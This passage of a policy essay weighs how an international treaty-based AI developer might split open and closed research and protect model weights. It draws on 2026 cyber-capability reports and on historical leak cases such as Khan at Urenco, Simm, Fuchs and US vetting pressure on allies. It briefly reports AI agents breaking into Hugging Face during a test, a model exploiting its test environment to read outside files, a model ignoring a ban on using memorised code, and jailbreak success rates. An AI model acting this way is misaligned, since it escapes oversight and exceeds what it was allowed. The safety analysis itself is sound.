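Advocates can reply that only a few independent experts need to inspect the secret work, as long as their careers do not depend on it. If a tenth of the documents in a large closed archive should have been public, an auditor who read 30 chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrongly closed document. However, the auditor would have to choose the documents from a complete list supplied by the leadership.

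Secrecy is also easier to notice in an organization that normally publishes. When a team that has published every few months stops, its colleagues and partner universities will ask why. In an alliance where most papers are secret, one more secret paper would attract no attention. This is an advantage over Euratom and NATO, although it does little to reveal programmes that start in the closed tier and never publish anything.

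### Pressure from rivals and from fear

Even a well-drawn boundary between open and closed research can move when a rival gets close. Brundage expects his project to take in ideas from all over the world but publish only some of its own. The project loses little by publishing a training method when it is far ahead, but once a rival is three months behind, almost any method that saves computing power starts to look like a security matter.

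Brundage's main reply is that pooling everyone's talent and computers would create a comfortable lead, giving the project time to be careful. That lead would depend on who joins. He acknowledges that the quality and number of outside projects would limit how long his proposed project could slow down, and that the partners could not put off the question of China for long. Without China, the project might be under the same pressure as today's companies, but including China would make members worry more about what they were showing one another.

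Progress can enlarge the closed tier even if nobody changes the rules. Juijn and colleagues would put every model above a risk threshold in the upper tier. In 2024 they thought the models then available were probably safe to publish. As AI improves, more models will pass any fixed threshold, until the tier meant as an exception contains most of the laboratory's best work. Members outside the upper tier would still have the research on older and smaller models, but not the advanced work they had joined for.

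Advocates could fairly answer that the threshold is meant to handle this, and that if more models are dangerous, the laboratory should keep more of them closed. Juijn and colleagues also plan for cases where less secrecy is needed. If private companies kept releasing models as good as the best closed ones, the laboratory would build on those instead of duplicating them in secret. Better defences, such as quicker repair of software flaws, might also eventually make it safe to raise a threshold.

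To avoid panicked decisions, the governance plan in the 2025 blueprint would link new restrictions to specific triggers before anyone was under pressure to act. That is better than improvising in the week after a theft, but the Member Representative Board would approve the plan and could presumably approve a looser one later. ESA's members changed what the agency did without approving a new text, by agreeing to read the existing one generously.

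The boundary between the tiers would be harder to move if the founders wrote a treaty that barred the leadership from putting capability scores or safety assessments in the closed tier. Training methods would be more difficult to assign to a tier, because the same paper might help a university check a model's safety and help a rival build a better model.

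## What an AI developer would need to keep secret, and for how long

The four views disagree first about how much of an AI developer's work is dangerous enough to keep secret. A developer modelled on CERN would publish its work with few exceptions, while Euratom's and NATO's rules let a single cautious government keep a great deal secret. AI companies faced the same question in 2026 and answered it differently for weights, training methods, test results and scientific findings.

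### Model weights

Model weights are the easiest item to justify keeping secret. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra combined unknown flaws in a hardened web browser so that merely opening a file in the browser let the model run commands on the computer.

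OpenAI released Astra anyway, but at first limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the restriction presumably cost it money, though it may also have been good advertising.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model, with identical weights, offered under two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organizations. Much of the protection lies outside the weights. For example, the earlier Fable 5 passed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model that could not complete them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A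 thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, without any of those filters.

The thief would still need hardware and some skill. For example, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up about 640 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer but not for a rented server.

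GLM-5.3's own safeguards are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of the time. They published through Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but the security company Irregular met even less resistance. The model refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But it completed only three, so a beginner cannot depend on it to carry out attacks.

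Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several benefits of open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run them without sending data to a provider and adapt them to their own work, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Defenders also use open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

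Restricted access can exclude people with a good claim to it. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) described Mythos 5.1 as limited to certain US organizations, which would exclude a hospital in Lisbon. A treaty-based developer could do better by vetting defenders in every member country.

### Training methods

A stolen training method is mainly useful to another developer, who also needs chips, data and engineers, in amounts that depend on the method. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, notes that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

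If Z.ai is right, someone who stole a post-training method for cyberattack could download a good model and apply the method to it. This might still take a lot of computing power, but more states and companies could afford it, and perhaps a rich criminal group. A method that makes pretraining cheaper helps only those who can pay for a very large training run. So the developer has more reason to hide a recipe for adding a hazardous capability than a general improvement in efficiency.

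Withholding a method does the most harm when the method makes models safer. When OpenAI tested its models against attempts to trick them into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model. OpenAI credits new training techniques but does not describe them in *Path to Astra*. Other developers could use these techniques to make their own models refuse such requests more often. Attackers might learn from the techniques where the refusals are weak, but they can already probe a model that is on sale. A treaty-based developer should probably lean towards publishing such methods.

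### Results of dangerous-capability tests

Companies have been fairly willing to publish findings about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic disclosed in its system card that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

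A score like this is of little use to an attacker, except perhaps a spy agency deciding which company to steal from, but the details behind it can be much more useful. While testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, OpenAI found that the model had used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI published the test results and the fact of the discovery, and began reporting the flaws themselves to V8's maintainers. Withholding the score as well would have deprived defenders of the warning without making them any safer.

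A treaty-based developer would also have to keep some test questions unpublished so that its tests measure ability instead of memory, though it could still show them to outside examiners. Testers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. When they forbade this in other tests, the model repeatedly did it anyway. OpenAI had a similar worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, so it built the newer set.

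### Scientific findings

Findings are the easiest thing for an AI developer to release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems on which the main result had not improved for at least ten years. They came from an internal version of Astra, weeks before its release. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Readers can check a proof and build on it without the model's weights, but they learn less about how well the model works. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each of the ten solutions, under $2,000, but not the number of failed attempts.

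Cryptography is an exception. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Astra's results include some in lattice cryptography, a family of codes that governments are adopting because they expect quantum computers to break the older ones. Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 having Mythos Preview, an earlier model, look for cryptographic weaknesses, and that it found some. If a result of this kind broke a code in everyday use, a competent programmer with some intercepted messages could exploit it without using the model.

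Hiding such a result permanently would leave banks relying on a broken code until somebody less scrupulous found the same weakness. The usual answer is to first tell the people who can repair the system and publish later, but publishing a repair before users have it can expose the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A developer with CERN's duty to publish could wait until users had the repair, because that duty has no deadline.

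### How far behind open models are

Even if a developer guards a hazardous model carefully, others are building their own. The usual way to measure how soon they catch up is to find an older closed model that performs as well as today's best open one and count the months between their releases.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open models lag behind the best models of any kind, using an index that combines many tests of ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Their test was generous, since an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from resampled scores. When they required it to have the higher score outright,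 the lag rose to six months. They think even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

In July AISI published a comparison of open and closed models on cyber skills alone. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open, matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. In 2025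 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. GLM-5.3 soon provided a test. Fasano and colleagues describe it as having strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before they wrote. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 a little further behind. His October figure comes from an Epoch AI index of about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to construct attacks. The Decoder reports a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months. The methods differ considerably, but all the estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months.

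### Why a lag does not show how fast a leak would spread

These figures measure how long other developers took to reach the same scores independently, including the time spent raising money, finding chips, training a model and deciding to release it. Someone who steals the weights can skip all of this and run the model the same day.

A leaked method would fall somewhere in between. A rival with spare chips and a suitable base model might reproduce it in weeks, while a group without either might never manage it. None of these studies tracked a leaked method from one developer to another, so the founders of an AI developer can't use the averages to estimate how quickly one would spread.

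The lag also does not measure how much time secrecy itself gains a developer. Part of it would remain even if every company published its methods, because some developers have fewer chips. But outsiders can shorten the lag by training their own models to imitate the answers of closed models that are on sale, a technique called distillation. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had done this. A developer that sold no access might keep its lead longer.

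The count of how far outsiders are behind also starts when a closed model is released. If Kokotajlo is right that companies have new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them, this count understates how far outsiders are behind the best existing model.

### How much time secrecy buys

Suppose a treaty-based developer is three months ahead of the leading companies, and open models are six months behind those companies. If it trains a model that can break into power stations, a company will have a similar model in about three months and anyone will be able to download one in about nine. Perfect security would not change either date. If the developer is behind the companies, it may be guarding something they already sell.

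These capabilities also become cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched or approached. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models that can run on consumer graphics chips take a year or less to match the best available.

A head start of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. The count comes from Anthropic itself, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it. But without the head start, attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time.

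The head start helps less against a pathogen. A software company can sometimes send out a repair in days, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture. AISI's lag may not apply here either, since AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests. How long a secret should last depends on what it is. A software flaw stops being dangerous once users have the repair, and hiding a model's weights achieves little once an equally capable model is free to download. A recipe for a pathogen might stay dangerous for decades. Euratom's grades, which last until every member agrees to lift them, would suit the recipe much better than the flaw or the weights.

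To gain more than a few months from secrecy, governments would also have to restrain developers outside the treaty, and in 2026 there was little sign of that. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use them for almost anything. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories pressing ahead with open models for cyber work while some American laboratories slow their releases. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it did not cover open ones.

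One open release of a capability ends its secrecy. If the members restrained only their own developer, an outsider might still publish the same capability, and the members would lose its benefits as well as the secret.

### Protecting weights from an intelligence service

A hazardous model is worth stealing until outsiders catch up, and the most capable thieves work for states. RAND's 2024 scale puts protection against their top-priority operations at level 5. AI Frontiers describes the attackers as organizations of more than 1,000 people with government computers, money and legal protection. They can spend years on one target. Hackers can attack the network while recruiters approach the staff and others tamper with chips before delivery or measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model.

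Stopping all this would probably take purpose-built data centres with armed guards, no connection to outside networks and no personal electronics in the sensitive rooms. Investigators would have to check where the hardware came from, and two people would have to approve each risky task. Background checks on staff can take months or years, and the developer would keep monitoring people after they passed. By one count, nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China, so many of the people a developer most wanted to hire might never pass the checks.

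The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that these demands would apply only to small groups, since most of a laboratory's work does not require direct access to the full weights. That supports Brundage's proposal for a closed tier that covers little beyond the weights. But Nevo also said that nobody had a reliable way to ensure that outsiders could not extract secrets from an AI system connected to the internet. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A developer that sold access over the internet, even from its own servers, would therefore struggle to reach level 5.

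In 2026 the models themselves became part of the security problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a cyber test, and an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, though Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists OpenAI's stricter measures, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and better encryption of the weights. OpenAI admits that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A treaty-based developer would have to accept similar delays, which would reduce the lead that made its secrets worth keeping.

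The same building could protect each new model in turn, which may justify such expense even though the secrets last perhaps six months. The spending would be most worthwhile if the developer stayed well ahead or if governments also restrained its rivals. Money alone might not be enough, though. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without a government's help, a developer may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

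## Whether several governments can keep a shared secret

A treaty-based AI developer would have several governments to help protect its weights. But a secret could also escape through any of those governments' vetting offices or officials, or through contractors, who would probably be spread across several countries. People who prefer a national project can turn this worry into a general rule that each added member makes a leak more likely.

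The best test of the rule is Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel a reactor, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the isotopes by weight. The three governments have developed this technology together since the early 1970s, and they have had to keep it secret while selling its product.

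### How the Treaty of Almelo protects centrifuge designs

The governments signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), puts a Joint Committee in charge. Each government has one representative with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee settles questions about classification and decides whether centrifuge information, licences or equipment may leave the three countries. It can also give the joint companies binding instructions, and it approves who owns them and where they build major plants.

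Unanimity lets any one government stop a transfer abroad. It also protects a careless government, because the committee can't decide on that government's security without its vote.

An annex treats secrets differently depending on where they came from. If Germany sends a rotor design to the Netherlands, the design carries a German grade and the matching Dutch one, and the Dutch may not lower the grade without German consent, which is ordinary originator control. If Urenco's engineers develop a new rotor, the Joint Committee directs how to grade it under a common policy. No government owns the result, even if its citizens did most of the work. This second rule could also cover a jointly trained AI model.

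Each government protects the shared secrets as it protects its own secrets of the same grade, but never below a minimum standard that all three have agreed on. Each also names an agency to run the protection system on its territory. When a shared secret goes missing, or someone reasonably suspects a leak, the Joint Committee must be told "without delay". Only the country where the leak happened may investigate and prosecute, but the others may submit evidence and are told the outcome.

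The committee can demand reports from the national agencies, but the treaty gives it no inspectors. The British and Germans therefore depend on the Dutch agency to tell them about Dutch failures.

Once the treaty has been in force for ten years, a government may leave with a year's notice, but the secrecy rules continue to apply until the members agree on replacements. No government has left, according to the Dutch government's register of parties, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*.

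### Centrifuges for France and the United States

Later agreements let other countries use the centrifuges without joining the group that designs them. A 1992 treaty, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), provided for a joint venture in the United States using the three countries' process. France followed with the Treaty of Cardiff, which took effect in July 2006, according to Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Cardiff (2005)* (2005). It made the French company Areva joint owner, with Urenco, of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which makes the centrifuges. The definitions in the treaty text published by the UK government keep ETC separate from both owners. In 2011 the four governments and the United States signed a further agreement on centrifuge plants in America, listed as Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (2011).

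The industry calls this "black box" supply. ETC installs closed machines, and the customer feeds in uranium gas and collects the enriched product without learning how to build a centrifuge. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so the restriction partly protected a commercial lead. But it also let both countries benefit from the technology without receiving the designs.

Ownership can also be separate from access. In 2013, when Urenco's shareholders were preparing to sell, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology because the governments, not the shareholders, were responsible for protecting it. Similarly, an AI developer could admit members that use its model through its servers but never hold the weights.

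### How Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a chronology from the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

A British government file on the affair, summarized in *Part 1* (2021), describes what Khan had access to. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco planned to produce at Almelo. He also spent several days in the "brain box", a sensitive part of the site, and somebody saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

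The file is inconsistent about his clearance. One passage says he was allowed to see only restricted documents but received secret ones through a misunderstanding. Another says he had clearance up to secret, and that a security officer had to retire for failing to tell the Joint Committee about him.

The British found no reason to believe that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his mind. He later asked a colleague to photograph centrifuge drawings, and there were offers of free trips to Pakistan. FDO took him off centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan at the end of the year.

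The colleague was Frits Veerman, a technical photographer. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) accepts that he called FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report suspicions about a foreign colleague, and called again when nothing seemed to happen. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. In September 1976 he detailed his suspicions to the parent company's directors, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, in the room.

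In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret material. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management and, by his own account, was told it would be better to burn it. FDO dismissed him the following year, citing a lack of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings had contributed to the dismissal.

### Which safeguard failed

Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, gave parliament the partners' account in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). Citizens of countries outside the venture could see its confidential information only if the Joint Committee agreed. Nobody had asked the committee about Khan or told it that he had gone to Pakistan, and it heard about the apparent breach only long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after stories had appeared in the press. Lamont said the Dutch had still not explained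 the delay satisfactorily.

Better vetting might not have caught Khan in 1972, since there may have been nothing to find. A background check assesses whether a government can trust someone with its secrets, which, as *Part 1* points out, is a different question from whether the person might help another country acquire a weapon. Asking the Joint Committee would have given Britain and Germany a chance to object, but they might have agreed, because few officials then saw Pakistan as a nuclear risk.

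The designs were lost because need-to-know was not enforced. FDO had some need for a metallurgist who could read German, but he did not have to take documents home or spend days in the most sensitive rooms to do that work. Poor follow-up made the loss worse. His managers had enough doubts to move him in 1975, and the security service heard Veerman's detailed account in 1976, yet the partners learned nothing for almost three more years.

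The delay mattered because Pakistan still had to buy parts. According to a document at the National Security Archive, a law student claimed that a Dutch firm, Van Doorne Transmissie, sent Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes in 1976 without an export licence. Pakistan also bought inverters, which regulate the electricity that drives a centrifuge. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had pressed Lamont for answers, argued that an early warning would have helped British officials see why Pakistan wanted the inverters. Britain did not restrict inverter exports until November 1978.

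### What the inquiries found

In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that its rules were adequate in principle but that the members had to apply them properly. It arranged closer monitoring and regular reports from the national authorities. The conclusion suited the governments that had written the rules, but it was largely right about access, since the existing rule, if applied, would have brought Khan's name before all three. It was less convincing about follow-up, because the rules still relied on each country to report its own mistakes.

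A Dutch government working group finished a report in October 1979, and the Dutch parliament received a version on 29 February 1980, according to Hansard (1980). Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the working group as saying that it could not prove conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained secret material through him. openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* records that the ministries released the report only in December 2005. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says that a secret report had already noted in July 1979 that Khan had access to a newer centrifuge, the 4-M.

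A judge in Amsterdam convicted Khan in his absence in November 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction over a procedural error. Prosecutors decided in 1986 that too much time had passed to prosecute him again. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, courts acquitted FDO and Van Doorne in 1984. By 2005 Khan's criminal file had disappeared. Archive inspectors thought it likely that officials had destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out other explanations.

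German engineers who had worked for MAN, another Urenco contractor, also leaked centrifuge designs, supplying them to Iraq in the late 1980s. A German court convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999. He was a citizen of a member state, so a rule about outsiders would not have stopped him. This leak and Khan's both came from contractors' staff, which should worry an AI developer that plans to train its models through private companies.

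### Spies inside NATO

NATO relies on each member to clear its own citizens, and the case of Herman Simm shows how badly that can fail. Simm ran the security department of Estonia's defence ministry and, according to RFE/RL, handled all of the country's top-secret NATO material. He had been working for Russian intelligence since the 1990s, so he was already a spy when Estonia joined the alliance in 2004 and its new allies began sending secrets to his office. An Estonian court sentenced him to 12½ years in prison in 2009. Western intelligence officials called the case NATO's most serious leak since the Cold War.

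The Simm case is about the closest historical example of a new member causing a new leak. Need-to-know rules and background checks gave little protection, because Simm's job was to receive and distribute secret documents and his own department oversaw clearances. A treaty-based AI developer that sent every member a full set of its secrets would create an office like his in each country.

Spies came from older member states too. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, worked at NATO headquarters from 1977 and passed thousands of pages to East Germany until the end of the Cold War. When he arrived, West Germany had been a member for more than twenty years. He would have been dangerous even in a much smaller alliance if he had held the same job at the same kind of headquarters.

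The headquarters also attracted spies. RFE/RL cites an Associated Press report from May 1984 that Belgium had expelled two Soviets accused of spying, bringing the total to eight in under two years. But spies also target national capitals, so these expulsions don't show that a joint headquarters leaks more than a ministry.

### Fuchs and the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project involved far fewer governments. The United States ran it with help from Britain and Canada. At its peak, more than 100,000 people worked on it, most of whom knew almost nothing about the bomb.

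In 1945, while working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. British security officers had reports about his politics, but they cleared him for secret work because the bomb programme needed physicists. When he went to America with the British team in 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance instead of investigating him thoroughly themselves.

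Fuchs would probably never have reached Los Alamos without the British partnership, which supports the claim that partnerships lead to leaks. Much as in Simm's case, one government accepted another's judgment of a man it could have examined for itself.

But the Soviet Union also had Theodore Hall and David Greenglass at Los Alamos. Both were Americans whom American authorities had admitted to the project. Hall, a physicist, also described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets. If the United States had worked alone, Moscow would have lost its best source but would still have had Hall and Greenglass.

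Los Alamos was more open internally than the rest of the project. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed their problems, although the army's security officers would have preferred them to know less. The meetings probably helped the scientists finish the bomb sooner, and also let people like Fuchs and Hall learn about work outside their own.

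### Members, people or vetting

A simple calculation helps to separate three possible causes of leaks: the number of members, the number of people with access, and the quality of vetting. Suppose that 500 people can see a secret, and that each independently has one chance in 10,000 of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is:

1 − 0.9999^500 ≈ 5%

The risk is the same whether the 500 people come from one country or ten. If one careless office cleared 50 of them, and each of those 50 has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the yearly risk rises to about 13.5%. The people that office cleared account for more than two-thirds of it.

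The risk rises by about as much if ten countries join and each gives access to another 100 well-vetted officials, bringing the total to 1,500 people. If the ten countries only use the product and never see the secret, the risk hardly changes.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and leakers don't always act independently. But the calculation shows that the number of members is a misleading guide to the risk of a leak, because a new member adds risk mainly by giving more people access or by screening them poorly.

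Vetting explains the cases better than membership does, though not perfectly. British authorities had information about Fuchs that should have worried them, and Estonia had put Simm in charge of the protections that should have caught him. Vetting explains Khan less well, and perhaps also Hall, who was young and had little history for an investigator to examine. But Khan, Simm and Fuchs all had wide access, and nobody watched them closely enough once they had it.

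A government that prefers a national project can fairly argue that working with partners spreads a secret to places it would not otherwise reach. Khan was in the Netherlands when he translated details of a German machine, and he had access to them because the Dutch and Germans were working together. The government can also argue that Britain and Germany could not supervise the Dutch, and that neither the clearance system nor the treaty's duty to report warned them.

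Supporters of a joint project can point to Hall and Greenglass, and to the rule that would have put Khan's name before three governments. A purely Dutch project would have had no such rule, and nobody abroad would have had the right to demand a report. Supporters can also point to France and the United States, which gained enrichment plants without receiving the designs. But they can't claim that the Treaty of Almelo kept centrifuges from spreading, because Khan took what he had learned to Pakistan, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

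### Leaks that nobody has found

These cases include only spies who were discovered, so they are not a representative sample. American codebreakers led investigators to Fuchs by reading old Soviet cables. The same cables pointed to Hall, but the public did not learn about him until the 1990s. Without that one codebreaking success, the Manhattan Project might look much more secure today.

Other possible leaks remain unresolved. *Kernenergie in Nederland* reports that two Czech trainees at FDO may have had access to secret centrifuge research from 1968, before the Treaty of Almelo. Even if they had access, that doesn't show they passed anything on.

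Cases where secrecy succeeded are even harder to count. Urenco may have stopped many thefts that it never announced, and a design that was never stolen leaves historians no theft to study. NATO has shared secrets among a very large number of people since 1949, but there is no public count of those people to compare with the number of known spies.

Joint projects may also look worse at keeping secrets because their members complain about one another. British ministers had good reason to tell parliament that the Dutch had broken the rules. A government that leaks its own secret can often keep quiet about it, so historians may know about a larger share of the leaks from joint projects than from national ones.

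### Copying weights and rebuilding a centrifuge

To use Khan's designs, Pakistan still needed special steel, inverters, a factory, and engineers who could make thousands of centrifuges spin without breaking. In 1979 Dalyell still hoped that suppliers could deny it some key parts. Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998, although it could probably have built one some years earlier.

A government that stole model weights would not need to build such a factory, so alerting the partners three years later, or even three weeks later, would help much less. Export controls on chips might limit how widely it could use the model, but chips have many ordinary uses and it may already own plenty. An AI developer would therefore have to rely much more on preventing theft than Urenco did.

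Weights are easier to protect than drawings in one respect, though, because nobody needs to read them. Engineers can work with a model through software that never gives them the file. A computer can also block or record attempts to copy several hundred gigabytes, whereas no guard at Almelo could tell what Khan had written on his pad. These controls work only if the computers are secure against the people who run them, including an administrator in a position like Simm's.

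Staff can carry training methods away in their heads, so the methods are much more like centrifuge designs. Khan is the closer precedent for them, and the developer would have to worry about staff who leave as well as those who copy files.

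## How one member's security services can gain control

By helping to protect an organization, a strong member's security services can gain a say in whom it hires, what its equipment does and who may read its files. They may not need to take secrets, as Khan did from a joint project. They gain a limited kind of control, in which a decision that the treaty leaves to the council or the director comes to depend on their government's agreement.

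The best-documented cases all involve the United States, partly because it was the strongest member of most postwar organizations and partly because outsiders can learn more from its press, courts and archives. A more secretive government might have done the same things without any court judgment recording them.

### How Britain came to accept American vetting

A government can openly influence its partners by writing the security rules they must follow. In 1947 the Truman administration began checking the loyalty of federal employees, and it wanted its allies to adopt similar checks. The method, positive vetting, means actively investigating people's backgrounds before letting them see secrets. Many British policymakers found it distasteful and doubted it worked. They preferred a lighter check, backed by tougher criminal penalties for leaks.

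While Britain and the United States disagreed about positive vetting, NATO's secrecy policy contained no rules on it. Roberts, the scholar who reconstructed NATO's policy, gives two reasons why Britain gave way in 1952. Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, British officials who spied for the Soviet Union, had defected the year before, and the United States had made clear that Britain must adopt positive vetting if it expected to receive information about nuclear weapons. The British government later conceded that the new policy was "alien to our traditional practices", but argued that the security of the state came before individual rights.

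NATO worked out its detailed security policy between 1953 and 1955. According to Roberts, American military planners took the lead and sometimes overrode civilian officials in other governments who thought the standards excessive. The US government was then preoccupied with disloyalty at home, and in January 1954 the Eisenhower administration boasted that more than 2,000 federal employees had already lost their jobs under its new loyalty rules. Canada objected to the NATO policy because it feared that the alliance's security bureau might gain an improper role in shaping national policies. Denmark and Italy also objected, but the policy was not narrowed.

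This gave the United States influence over what kind of person could do secret work in London or Copenhagen, although each government still decided which of its own citizens to clear. The requirement began as a condition for receiving American secrets and later became part of NATO's written standard. The ATOMAL treaty of 1964 relied on the same bargaining power.

Britain almost certainly changed its policy reluctantly. It is less clear how much American pressure contributed, because Fuchs's confession in 1950 had given both the Americans and British ministers good reason to distrust British checks.

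Such rules can also affect people who never apply for a clearance. In 2001 Canada amended its access-to-information law to let the government remove the right to appeal when it withheld information supplied by allies. The amendment did not require a vote or a public request from any ally, but the justice minister told parliament that allies would not share information without a guarantee of confidentiality.

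### The American loyalty programme at the United Nations

United Nations staff, like CERN staff, are supposed to serve the organization and take no instructions from governments. In the early 1950s a US Senate committee asked some American UN staff whether they were communists or had taken part in subversive activity. Eleven refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and the Secretary-General dismissed them.

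A commission of jurists had advised him to avoid employing any American whom he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States. It also advised that governments should respect his independence and that the choice of staff was his. President Truman cited both pieces of advice when he ordered loyalty checks on Americans at the UN in January 1953. The text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes later amendments, sets out the procedure:

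1. The Secretary-General sends the US Secretary of State the names of American employees and applicants.
2. Investigators search the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies.
3. If they find anything derogatory, the FBI carries out a full investigation.
4. A loyalty board of at least three American civil servants offers the person a hearing, with a lawyer and the right to question witnesses.
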